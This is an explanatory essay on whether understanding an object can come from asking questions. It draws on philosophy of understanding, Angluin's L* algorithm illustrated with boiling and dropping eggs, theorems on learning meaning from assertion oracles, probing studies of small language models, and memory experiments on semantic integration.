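Zheng and colleagues' embedding showed that a compact model fitted to answers can predict new ones. But a system can compress its answers without capturing the structure of the object. Leaving aside the air cell, an egg has four layers: the shell, shell membrane, white and yolk. There are twelve questions of the form "Does X surround Y?" A program could store all twelve answers, or it could use one rule and answer "yes" if X comes before Y in the alphabet. The rule gets all twelve right, but it depends only on the layers' names. If we call the white "albumen", the rule implies that the albumen surrounds the shell, and if we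 apply it to the Earth, it puts the core outside the crust.

More questions would help here. An asker who also had answers about the Earth, onions and golf balls, or about eggs in French, would soon have to give up the alphabetical rule. Varied questions make a false shortcut harder to find, but no finite set of answers excludes every rival rule, as the "grue" example illustrates.

A compressed model can also have the right structure but give some wrong answers. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On an imagined test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But if the table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for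 1.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 11 metres.

According to Chen and colleagues, which system understands falling objects better depends on whether understanding means having the right internal model or being able to do the right things. People who hold the first view will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, and people who hold the second can prefer it too because it handles new cases. Chen and colleagues endorse neither view, but one of their examples gives a reason not to infer a correct internal model from good performance. A system trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

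The philosopher John Searle would say that even a well-compressed answerer lacks understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting alone in a room and following English instructions for handling Chinese characters. His written replies convince people outside that he speaks Chinese. Some critics said the man is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the characters meant.

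Searle's argument allows the instructions to be as compact as anyone likes, so if it works, it applies to far more than lookup tables. But it assumes that the man would understand Chinese if the system he memorised did, and his critics can deny that. The man alone may also not be the right thing to assess. Zhang and colleagues let either a person or a person with a notebook count as the subject of understanding, depending on the context, although they think that understanding a multiplication table from memory differs importantly from understanding it with notes. Block also disagrees with Searle, and thinks some systems in which a person shuffles symbols would be intelligent if the causal relations among the systems' states matched those among our mental states.

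The man most obviously lacks any way to connect the character for "egg" to an egg. This is the problem of grounding, and asking more questions wouldn't solve it, because the answers would only give him more characters.

### Why the features belong together

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin asked what makes a concept coherent. The standard answer at the time was similarity, measured by shared features. Murphy and Medin objected that a plum and a lawnmower share any number of features, such as taking up space and being unable to hear well. Like Watanabe, they concluded that counting shared features explains nothing without some way to select the relevant ones. They proposed that people's background theories determine which features are relevant. A "theory" here can be any set of beliefs about how things work, scientific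 or not.

In Murphy and Medin's best-known example, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and onlookers may well conclude that he is drunk. Nobody's list of the features of drunk people includes this behaviour, but people believe that alcohol impairs judgement, which explains what he did. This theory lets them apply the concept of drunkenness to behaviour they have never associated with it.

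An asker's notebook might list, on separate lines, that an eggshell has thousands of tiny pores, that the air cell grows as the egg ages, and that a stale egg tends to float. A theory connects these facts: water evaporates through the pores and air replaces it, so the egg gets lighter without shrinking until it is less dense than water. Someone who knows this theory can also answer questions that aren't in the notebook. For example, they can work out that coating an egg with oil would make it take longer to float, because the oil blocks the pores.

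Theories may also explain some of the weights from the previous section. Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people accept a straight banana as a banana more readily than a straight boomerang as a boomerang, though both objects are typically curved. A list would include "curved" for both, but a person with even a rough idea of how boomerangs fly knows that the curve matters more to a boomerang than to a banana.

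The best reply to Murphy and Medin is that an asker can ask "why?". The floating egg can be explained in one sentence, and their argument is compatible with people learning theories by asking for them, as children constantly do. They were arguing against the idea that a concept is a list of features, so their objection is mainly to that account of how concepts are stored.

Learning by questions may also be limited, because an explanation only helps someone who can use it. The sentence about the floating egg means little to an asker who doesn't know what density is. The asker can ask about density too, but the answer will rely on other ideas, such as weight and volume. A person who starts with everyday theories can build on them, but it is less clear how someone who started with none would begin.

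We could also demand more from the asker than most people could supply. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. If an adequate concept of a zip required a full theory of zips, few of us would have that concept. Murphy and Medin don't require such a complete theory, but the less theory a concept requires, the more easily an asker can get it from a few answers.

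### Recovering a lost fact

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part Of You*, distinguishes connected knowledge from isolated facts by asking whether you could regenerate what you know if someone deleted it from your mind. He describes an arithmetic program that stores the statement that seven plus six is thirteen and plays it back on request. If the statement disappears, the program can't recover it until a person types it in again. Similarly, someone who knows only as a brute fact that two plus four is six can't work out what two plus five is.

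The essay builds on a warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programs that represented "happiness is a state of mind" by linking a symbol named HAPPINESS to one named STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing these names with arbitrary labels, such as G1073, to see whether the programmer still admired the system. The program runs exactly as before, but nobody can tell what it is about. The English names had made the program seem to contain knowledge that only its readers had.

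Knowledge can pass Yudkowsky's test to different degrees. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he lost every proof of it, but he is less sure he would rediscover the theorem if he lost all knowledge of the theorem too. The stack of five blocks shows the same thing. If one of the twenty answers goes missing, the two rules about "above" can restore it in sixteen cases. In the other four, the missing answer is that a block is above its immediate neighbour, and nothing else in the record implies it.

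A reader of the essay who goes by Nominull raised a problem for the test. Nominull memorises as little as possible and derives the rest when needed, so what remains in memory is already compressed, and random deletions would soon make it unrecoverable. In the blocks example, four facts about neighbours are enough to derive all twenty answers, but an asker who keeps only those four can't restore any that are deleted. Someone who has copied out all twenty can lose most of them and still recover the full set. So if we applied the test to everything in memory, the wasteful notebook would do better than the compact model.

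The test makes more sense when applied to a system's answers than to the parts of the model that produce them. Applied that way, the asker with four facts passes sixteen times out of twenty, and the one with a bare list and no rules never passes. Even then, some facts are arbitrary. Another reader, Doug_S., pointed out that you couldn't derive the Spanish word for "desk" from anything else you know. Nobody could work out from first principles that a particular egg weighs 60 grams either, and forgetting its weight doesn't show a poor understanding of eggs.

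Other facts fall between these extremes. One reader noted that somebody who forgot that light is waves, but remembered that light and waves both produce interference patterns, could work it out again. This is a good guess, not a deduction. An asker who had forgotten that eggshells have pores might recover that fact in the same way, by remembering that oiled eggs lose less water.

The test is an objection only to storing answers, since an asker could pass it by connecting them. But Yudkowsky also objects to relying on questions, because someone who has only heard facts about "beavers" may not recognise one, while someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log will recognise the next one, whatever people call it. He thinks telling an AI facts it couldn't learn for itself carries this danger.

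A description can sometimes be enough to recognize an unfamiliar object. A zoo visitor who has never seen a beaver, but has heard that it is a large brown rodent with a broad flat tail, will probably find the right enclosure. The description works because the visitor has already seen rodents and tails. It follows that an asker needs some words connected to experience, but not that the asker must have encountered the particular object.

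### Grasping how truths depend on one another

Many philosophers of knowledge distinguish knowing a collection of truths from understanding a subject. Jonathan Kvanvig held in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that a person can know many unrelated things, but that understanding requires grasping how pieces of information are related, including which ones explain others.

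One of Kvanvig's own examples, however, suggests that being able to answer every question may amount to understanding. He imagines someone who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, using stored information rather than guessing. Kvanvig treats her as clearly understanding the subject. He used the example to argue that people can understand something even if they got the information partly by luck, not to defend lists of answers. Still, if she can answer *any* question, she can answer questions about what explained what. Block's machine is a reason to doubt the natural assumption that nobody could answer those questions without seeing the connections.

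Catherine Elgin, in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), also takes understanding to involve a whole body of information that is answerable to evidence and that a person can use to reason and act. But she doesn't think every part of it has to be true. Scientists understand real gases partly by means of the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Similarly, it is false but useful to treat an egg as a perfectly smooth oval. A notebook of only true answers would leave this out, although it might be the quickest way to estimate how much an egg holds. Chen and colleagues report the opposing view, that when an idealisation helps us understand something, the help doesn't come from its inaccurate parts. An asker can avoid the dispute by asking which simplifications people find useful, and for what.

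Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes grasping as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. A person who merely repeats that stale eggs float because they have lost water has the explanation but may fail to apply it to the oiled egg.

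Of the philosophers discussed here, Hills comes closest, in her work on moral knowledge, to objecting to questions as a way of gaining understanding. You can know that an act is wrong because a reliable friend says so, but she argues that you can't normally understand why it is wrong just by taking the friend's word for it. If the same is true of objects such as eggs, no number of trusted answers will be enough for understanding.

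However, the claim is about taking someone's word, and an asker can do more than that. Students do come to understand things from what their teachers tell them, usually by trying out an explanation on cases the teacher didn't mention. An asker who only records the answers skips this step, but could include it by using the answers to build and check a model.

As Chen and colleagues explain, the philosopher James Woodward ties grasping to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as if an egg's shell had no pores or the egg were in salt water. An asker could try to skip the work of grasping by asking all these questions and keeping the answers, but the number of questions grows as quickly as the number of conversations on Block's tapes. If thirty features of an egg and its surroundings could each be as they are or different, there are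 more than a billion combinations, so anyone who can deal with all of them is almost certainly using something better than a list.

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks a system could give excellent answers without grasping anything (*What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, Big Questions Online). His example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It correctly identified Aeolic as a dialect of ancient Greek but also gave Toronto as a US city. Strevens recalls that as a boy he knew covalent bonds hold water molecules together, but "covalent" was little more than a glamorous word to him. Asking him to define it would have revealed how little he understood. He imagines an improved Watson that could define any term and solve textbook problems, and says it still wouldn't understand, because it would have only statistical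 associations between words. It might learn that the view from a point on a rotating sphere changes, without seeing that this happens because the sphere is opaque and light travels in straight lines.

This argument is about how Watson got its answers. It would not apply to a system that worked out the view from the geometry, even if the system had learned all the geometry by asking. Strevens is fairly optimistic that somebody might one day build a machine with genuine understanding. He also admits that nobody has much of a theory of what grasping is, which makes it hard to prove that an asker who passes every test of grasping is still missing something.

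Some philosophers think the missing element is imagination. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two to scale, as a bowling ball and a peppercorn. The person seems to gain a deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind, which only a conscious being may be able to have. If so, no amount of integrating the answers would overcome this objection to relying on questions. But readers who have never seen the scale model can get much of the benefit from the words "a bowling ball and a peppercorn", provided they have come across both objects.

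## What can be proved about learning a thing only by asking?

A model fitted to some answers can still be wrong about the questions nobody asked, and the arguments so far don't establish how many answers would prevent this. For certain simple machines, there are proofs of how many are enough. In "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore imagined an experimenter trying to work out what kind of machine is inside a sealed box by pressing its buttons and watching its lights.

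Moore's boxes contain finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed, finite number of states. The current state determines the machine's output, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. Turing's wheel, for example, has three states (its positions), two inputs (the lever on or off) and two outputs (the lamp on or off).

### Why tests alone can't identify an unknown machine

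Suppose a box has ten digit keys, a reset button and a light. Someone tries every sequence of one to four digits, 11,110 in all, resetting the box before each attempt, and the light never comes on. The box may be a dud with only one state, or a lock with a five-digit combination. The lock would have seven states: one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to five, and one for a mistake. Trying every five-digit sequence would rule out that lock but not one with a six-digit combination.

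Moore proved that no finite set of tests can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing in advance. For any machine and any finite set of tests, there is another machine that behaves identically after a reset until the longest test is over, and then does something different. This second machine uses a counter to track the steps, and it needs only a finite number of states because it only has to count to the length of the longest test.

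If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, however, trying every sequence of up to 2n − 2 inputs is enough to determine its behavior, because any two machines of that size that ever behave differently will do so on some sequence of that length or shorter. For Turing's wheel, that means only 31 sequences of up to four lever settings. For a box with ten keys and at most seven states, it means more than a trillion sequences of up to twelve digits. Even an experimenter who knows that the box is a lock with a five-digit combination may have to try all 100,000 combinations, since each failure rules out only one.

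### Learning about an egg from thirteen answers

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that an asker can learn any finite-state machine efficiently by using two kinds of question. In a membership question, the asker asks what the machine shows after a given sequence of inputs. In an equivalence question, the asker presents a complete guess at the machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a sequence for which the guess gives the wrong answer. Angluin called a source that answers both kinds correctly a "minimally adequate teacher". Such a teacher is an oracle, which in a proof is an idealised source that answers every permitted question correctly.

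Her method is called L∗ ("L star"). It keeps the answers in an observation table, where each row stands for what has happened so far and each column for what happens next. Some rows are main rows, and the table also has a row for each main row followed by one more input. *Learning Automata* (2024), a set of course notes adapted from Angluin's paper, gives the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Fill in the table by asking membership questions.
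2. Check that every row matches some main row. If one doesn't, make it a main row. When they all match, the table is "closed".
3. Check that main rows with the same entries still match after the same further input. If two don't, add a column that separates them. When they all do, the table is "consistent".
4. Build a machine with one state for each different pattern of entries among the main rows, and ask the teacher whether it is right.
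5. If the teacher gives a counterexample, make it and all its beginnings into main rows, then go back to step 1.

We can try this on a simplified egg. The two inputs are boiling the egg until it is hard and dropping it on a tiled floor. The asker can find out only whether any of the egg has run out of its shell. Every question starts with a fresh egg.

The table starts with one main row, for the fresh egg, and one column, for doing nothing further. The asker asks whether anything has run out of the egg, and the answer is "no" for a fresh or boiled egg and "yes" for a dropped one. No main row contains a "yes", so "drop" becomes a main row. The asker learns from two more questions that the answer is still "yes" after the spilled egg is boiled or dropped again. The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives a machine with two states, whole and spilled, in which dropping a whole egg always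 spills it.

This guess fits all five answers but is wrong. The teacher gives the counterexample "boil, drop", because nothing runs out of a hard-boiled egg. The asker makes "boil" and "boil, drop" into main rows and asks three more questions to complete the table. The fresh egg and the boiled egg have the same entry, "no", but they give different answers after a drop. So the asker adds a column for dropping the egg once more, which takes another five questions.

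| What has happened to the egg | Has any run out? | Would any have run out after one more drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| Drop | Yes | Yes |
| Boil | No | No |
| Boil, drop | No | No |
| Drop, boil | Yes | Yes |
| Drop, drop | Yes | Yes |
| Boil, boil | No | No |
| Boil, drop, boil | No | No |
| Boil, drop, drop | No | No |

The first four rows, which are the main rows, contain three patterns, corresponding to the states we would call raw, spilled and hard-boiled. Nobody told the asker that an egg could be hard-boiled, so the asker had to add that state to account for the answers. The teacher accepts the new guess. Thirteen membership questions and two equivalence questions have therefore produced a model that is right about every sequence of boiling and dropping, including sequences of a hundred steps that nobody asked about. By the standard of integration, the model is adequate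 for questions about spilling.

The method always finishes, taking at most m guesses for a machine with m states. If two histories leave the machine in the same state, everything that follows will be the same, so their rows must match. The table can therefore never contain more than m distinct rows, and each wrong guess leads to at least one new distinct row.

*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, works out the number of questions for a later version of L∗. This version uses each counterexample more economically. The guess starts in the right state and ends with the wrong answer, so it must go wrong somewhere along the sequence, and the asker can find the place by repeatedly halving the stretch that contains it. With k possible inputs and counterexamples of at most n steps, the number of membership questions is at most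 about

m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n.

Learning a machine with 1,000 states and two inputs would take about three million membership questions and 1,000 guesses, if counterexamples are up to a million steps long. Trying every sequence of up to 1,998 inputs would take more than 2¹⁹⁹⁸ questions.

### How much the teacher contributes

The asker's first guess about the egg agreed with every answer so far, but the teacher pointed out that boiled eggs behave differently. With only two inputs, the asker would soon have tried "boil, drop" anyway. A counterexample can save far more questions in the case of the lock. If the asker guesses that the box is a dud, the teacher replies "No, 73914 turns on the light", a code that might otherwise have taken 100,000 membership questions to find.

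Even with counterexamples, no method can learn finite-state machines efficiently using only equivalence questions, so the asker still needs the other questions. An asker could present every possible machine to the teacher, starting with the smallest, and would eventually reach the right one, but this could take an enormous number of guesses.

Anyone with a kitchen can answer membership questions about real eggs by boiling and dropping them, but it's hard to say who could judge whether a whole model is right, as the teacher must. One substitute for that judgment is to test the model on randomly chosen questions. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987), Angluin compared equivalence questions with this approach, which aims for a model that is probably approximately correct. If a model is wrong about more than 1% of questions, its chance of passing 459 random tests is less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about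 1%. The bound on how many odd-one-out judgments an embedding needs gives the same kind of assurance.

A random test is weak when a rare case matters. An asker who guesses that no combination opens the five-digit lock, and tries 459 at random, has less than half a percent chance of hitting the one that does. The guess would be correct for 99.999% of combinations but wrong for the one that opens the lock.

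L∗ also assumes that the asker can start again with a fresh copy for each question. Moore described a machine in which every pair of states has a test that tells them apart, but no single run reveals which state the machine started in, because the input that would settle one possibility destroys the evidence about another. Similarly, someone with a single egg can find out what happens if they incubate it or if they boil it, but not both. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found a way to do without resets for many machines, using a sequence of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. This doesn't help with the egg, because boiling it can't be reversed.

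The asker must also know all the possible inputs from the start. If those inputs don't include freezing, L∗ will never learn that a frozen egg can split its shell.

Even with these assumptions, the method is useful for things that people have built. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that it has many applications in designing systems and verifying that they work. Engineers know which inputs their systems accept and can usually restart them, although checking a complete guess often takes the most work.

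### The same behaviour from different insides

The proof guarantees that the asker's model will behave like the egg, but not that it will work the same way inside. The "hard-boiled" state in the table doesn't record that the proteins in the white have set. An imitation egg filled with a resin that hardens in boiling water would produce the same table. If Turing's wheel had six positions, with lamps at the third and sixth, L∗ would still produce a machine with three states.

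L∗ also merges any states that the chosen output can't distinguish. A boiled egg with a cracked shell and one with an intact shell share a state in the table because neither spills.

This limits what the proof can show someone who thinks understanding depends on what goes on inside. Moore's experimenter could never tell Block's conversation machine from a person who gave the same replies. But the proof does answer the objection that storing facts can only produce a longer list. Even if a teacher read every answer about Turing's wheel from a printed table, the asker would still end up with a three-state machine. Researchers later used the same principle, that histories leading to the same state must allow the same continuations, to test the maps implied by language models.

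### Asking whether two expressions mean the same

Finite-state machines respond to inputs, but much of what people learn by asking concerns what words mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text couldn't learn meaning. One of their examples was a system that had read a great deal of code but never seen it run, which they argued couldn't know what the programs do. One reply is that programmers also write tests, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which specify what the code should produce.

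In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how much a learner could work out from such statements. Their learner can ask an "assertion oracle" only whether expressions e and e′ have the same value in context κ, and is never told what the value is. In code, the context is the rest of the program.

Their standard for success is called emulation, and it involves two programs. The first, μ, may put any finite number of questions to the oracle, and it produces notes on one expression at a time. The second, δ, receives the notes on two expressions and the context but can't ask anything. Emulation succeeds if, for every language in the class the learner might face, every context, and every pair of expressions that are valid there,

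e and e′ have the same value in κ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is "yes".

Whether this is possible depends on the language. Merrill and colleagues call a language "strongly transparent" if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid. In ordinary arithmetic, "2+6" always equals 8. A language with variables isn't strongly transparent, since "x" may be 2 in one program and 5 in another.

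Their first theorem is that assertions are enough to emulate every strongly transparent language. The proof describes how to do it:

1. Put all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, with shorter strings first.
2. Go through them in order, asking the oracle whether each has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first that does, and write down its position in the order.

The search always ends, because it will reach the expression itself if nothing earlier matches. Expressions with the same value share a first match, so they get the same number, and expressions with different values get different numbers. The second program only has to check whether the two numbers are equal, and strong transparency guarantees that the result holds in every context. With "2+2" and "3+1", both searches stop at "4", so the learner can determine that the two are equal without comparing them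 to each other.

The method is too slow to be practical. Ten digits and a plus sign form more than 2.5 billion strings shorter than ten symbols, and a search for a ten-digit number would have to go through all of them first. The learner also asks new questions about each new expression, so this theorem offers less integration than L∗, which extends a small set of answers to an unlimited number of unasked questions.

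Merrill and colleagues extend the theorem to other relations, such as one claim implying another. For these, the notes on an expression consist of the oracle's answers about how it relates to every string up to and including itself. For any two expressions, the later one's notes therefore contain the answer about how the two are related. This learner is a lookup table whose notes may grow exponentially with the length of the expression, but it meets the definition of emulation. So emulation is a version of the standard of answering, and the theorem is not evidence that the learner has a single conception of anything.

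### When no finite number of questions is enough

The second theorem concerns a family of languages called LEQ. Each language has a secret number M, which may be any whole number from zero up, or infinite. The language contains small Python programs that print whether a number n, written in the program, is less than M. It also contains programs that are identical except that they always print "True". The learner must be able to tell, for every n, whether the first kind of program also prints "True".

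Suppose M is infinite, so the check always gives "True". The learner asks about various values of n, gets the answer "same" each time, and eventually has to stop. If the largest value it asked about was 500, its answers and notes would have been the same with M at 501. But the check would then give "False" for n = 501 and above. A second program that receives the same notes for both languages can't be right about both, however powerful it is. Merrill and colleagues conclude that no learner can emulate the whole family by asking about assertions.

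The argument resembles the one about locks with longer and longer combinations. None of the programs is difficult, and anyone who knew the secret number could run them all. Merrill and colleagues compare this number to a cryptographic key.

Finding out how much weight an egg can bear involves a question of the same form: does it survive a load of n grams? A learner that has heard only "yes" can't exclude an unbreakable egg. But every real egg has a finite limit, so the learner can find it by counting upwards until the answer changes. If the learner also knows that the limit is below a million grams, it can find it in about twenty questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues make a similar point about halving when n has a known maximum. The impossibility result requires both an unlimited range and the possibility that no limit exists.

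What can be learned also depends on which questions the learner may ask. The assertion oracle answers questions about particular cases, as Angluin's membership questions do, but it doesn't correct guesses. A learner with a minimally adequate teacher could guess that M is infinite. The teacher would either agree or give an n for which the check returns "False", and the learner could then find M by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

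### Language models trained on statements of equality

Both theorems describe ideal learners. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether real language models could learn in a similar way in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They generated sentences of propositional logic from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They then trained models from scratch on 819.2 million statements that one sentence equals another, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". No statement had a bare "true" or "false" on either side, so the training data never directly showed which sentences were true.

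They trained two kinds of model, each with about 87 million adjustable numbers. One, built like GPT-2, predicted the next symbol, and the other, built like RoBERTa, filled in blanks. To test what a model had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to decide from the model's internal numbers whether two unseen sentences had the same truth value. They also tested the model without a probe by having it complete a statement with "true" or "false".

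The first language was strongly transparent. In the second, "not true" also turned each "true" in the neighbouring part of the sentence into "false", and "not false" turned each "false" there into "true". For example, "(not true) or (true or false)" is true in ordinary logic but false in the second language.

| Model | Test | Transparent language | Language with side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next symbol | Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
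| Predicts the next symbol | Stronger probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Predicts the next symbol | No probe | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fills in blanks | Simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Fills in blanks | Stronger probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Fills in blanks | No probe | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Probes trained on models whose internal numbers were still random scored 50%, the same as guessing. The trained models therefore learned something about truth from statements of equality alone, at least in the transparent language. Bender and Koller doubted that a model trained only on text could do simple sums, and this result answers that doubt for logic, though not for arithmetic.

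The lower scores for the second language show that it was harder for these models to learn from the same kind of data. Sentences with side effects take more steps to evaluate, which may explain some of the difference. The scores aren't an instance of the impossibility theorem, which requires infinitely many candidate languages. A program can emulate any single language whose values a computer can work out, because the rules could be built into the program.

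More surprisingly, the next-symbol model apparently needed statements that a sentence equals itself to learn what the equals sign meant, even though such statements carry no information about logic. With only statements of the form "a = b", the model scored 50.5% on the simple probe, no better than guessing. Adding the reversed statement, "b = a", left the score at 50.3%. Adding "a = a" and "b = b" instead raised it to 92.7%, and adding all three raised it to 98.8%. So an asker may have to ask some questions whose answers seem too obvious to record.

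Wu and colleagues also studied English. If Lois Lane doesn't know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, she can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. They proved that any language with contexts like this isn't strongly transparent, provided that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. They then trained a probe on the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT to recognise such contexts. The probe had to distinguish equivalent pairs, such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", from pairs that aren't equivalent, such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space".

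The probes scored 100% on simple sentences, but they could do this by detecting verbs such as "wants" alone. When each sentence combined one clause of each kind, so that the verbs no longer indicated the answer, the probes scored 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. Further training on the task suggested that such models might be able to learn the distinction. BERT was released in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, so these results are little evidence of what today's much larger models can represent.

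### From formal languages to real things

Merrill and colleagues don't prove anything about natural languages, but they think a similar impossibility result probably holds there. They sketch an English version of LEQ in which a speaker says "There is a number" and then makes claims about it without saying which number it is. One reason for caution is that emulation allows no mistakes, whereas people count as understanding a language even if they sometimes slip. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a definition that tolerates some errors might be closer to what we mean by understanding. An asker who misjudges eggs only under absurd loads could still meet that looser definition.

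In their formal languages, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text. In English, what "that egg" refers to can also depend on where somebody is pointing. They expect this to make learning harder, since the oracle can't show the learner what is being pointed at, but they leave a proof to future work. They also accept that if understanding a word means identifying the thing it stands for, a system without grounding lacks that understanding from the start. Emulation requires only that the learner's notes preserve which expressions have the same value, and they could do that without connecting any expression to an actual egg.

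Real sources of answers also disagree. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues consider two ways of asking about beliefs instead of facts. If the oracle says two claims match only when they match in every case that a single author thinks possible, results like the two theorems still hold. If there are many authors and the oracle says "yes" whenever the claims match for at least one of them, the outcome is worse.

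Suppose Ann thinks that an egg is neither boiled nor stale. Ben agrees that it isn't boiled, but the learner doesn't know whether he thinks it is stale. Ann rejects both "It is boiled" and "It is stale", so the two match for her, and the oracle answers "yes" whatever Ben thinks. The learner can't tell from this answer whether anyone believes that the egg is stale, and repeating the question wouldn't help.

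## Can people picture a thing from words alone?

L∗ builds a model because it specifies what to do with each answer. People who hear an object described follow no such procedure, but psychologists have found that they often combine the facts anyway.

### Joining facts about one scene

In 1971, John Bransford and Jeffery Franks read people 24 sentences about four scenes. One scene consisted of four facts: some ants were in the kitchen, they ate the jelly, the jelly was sweet, and it was on the table. Each sentence gave one, two or three of a scene's facts, and sentences from different scenes alternated. People answered a question about each sentence, so they had no reason to expect a memory test. They then rated how sure they were that they had heard various sentences before, from −5 (certain they hadn't) to +5 (certain they had).

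People gave the highest ratings to sentences that combined all four facts about a scene, such as "The ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly which was on the table," even though they had not heard these sentences before. They could hardly tell the sentences they had heard from new ones about the same scene, but they correctly rejected sentences that mixed facts from different scenes. After further studies, Bransford and Franks (1972) concluded in *The abstraction of linguistic ideas* that listeners spontaneously combine related sentences into one description, which may contain more than any single sentence did.

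James and Hillinger (1977), in *The role of confusion in the semantic integration paradigm*, objected that people would produce the same results without combining anything. The sentences were so similar that people would struggle to remember individual ones, and a sentence that repeated more of the material would be more likely to seem familiar. People's rejection of mixed sentences shows only that they kept track of which facts went together, which they could do with four separate lists.

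Better evidence comes from people who "remember" a fact that nobody told them. *Memory for mental models of spatial descriptions* (Payne, 1993) describes a 1972 experiment in which some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Later, they tended to think they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles rested beside the log tended not to make this mistake. The change from "them" to "it" is the same in both cases, so similar wording can't explain the difference. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, but it may not be if they are beside the log. The mistake would not appear in a notebook that contained only the original sentence.

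### Facts that stay separate

People can understand every sentence of a description and still fail to put the facts together. Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reproduces a passage in which a seashore is a better place than the street, running is at first better than walking, birds seldom get too close, and a rock will serve as an anchor. The passage sounds like nonsense until the reader learns it is about flying a kite.

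Bransford and Marcia Johnson used passages like this to measure how much context helps. One described washing clothes without mentioning clothes. People who learned the topic before hearing the passage recalled an average of 5.8 of its 18 ideas, compared with 2.7 for people who learned it afterward and 2.8 for people who never learned it.

Another passage was about a man with an electric guitar serenading a woman at a high window, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up beside her. Some people saw a picture of the scene, while others saw one with the same objects in the wrong arrangement.

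| What people saw or heard | How well they understood (1 to 7) | Ideas recalled, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage once, no picture | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Passage twice, no picture | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Correct picture after the passage | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Rearranged picture before the passage | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Correct picture before the passage | 6.1 | 8.0 |

Recall barely improved when people heard all the facts a second time or saw the right objects in the wrong arrangement. They needed to know how the objects were related, and to know it early enough to use while listening. A single sentence can describe the arrangement, so they didn't necessarily need a picture.

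The topic "washing clothes" works differently, because it helps only people who already know something about washing clothes. They have the kind of background theory that Murphy and Medin thought holds a concept together. If someone had never come across an egg, telling them that a set of facts is about "an egg" would not help.

### Layouts in the mind

If people combine facts by imagining an arrangement, a description that fits two arrangements should be harder to reason from than a description that fits just one. Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne tested this with descriptions of tableware. In one description, the jug is to the right of the cup, the plate is to the left of the cup, the knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug. It follows that the knife is to the left of the fork, although no sentence relates the two.

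Now suppose the second sentence places the plate to the left of the jug instead. The cup and plate could be in either order, but the knife is still to the left of the fork. People found problems like this harder, although someone who reasoned by applying rules to a list of sentences should find this version easier, because it states that the plate is to the left of the jug, which they would otherwise have to work out. Payne reports that the number of possible arrangements predicted how difficult people found the problems, but the logical form of the sentences did not. The new version also contains an irrelevant sentence about the cup, which might have distracted people. Still, the result is evidence that they were doing something other than applying rules to a list of sentences.

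According to *Dealing with indeterminacy in spatial descriptions* (2007), studies of reasoning have found that when a description fits two arrangements, people tend to represent only one of them.

Kannan Mani and Johnson-Laird asked in 1982 whether people remember a layout differently when its description also fits other layouts. Each description used four sentences to place five objects, such as a bookshelf, chair, table, sideboard and bed. Half the descriptions were determinate (they fitted only one layout) and half were indeterminate (they fitted more than one). After reading each description, people decided whether a diagram matched it. They then took a surprise memory test in which they ranked four descriptions by how closely each resembled one they had read: the original, a rewording that described the same layout, and two descriptions of other layouts.

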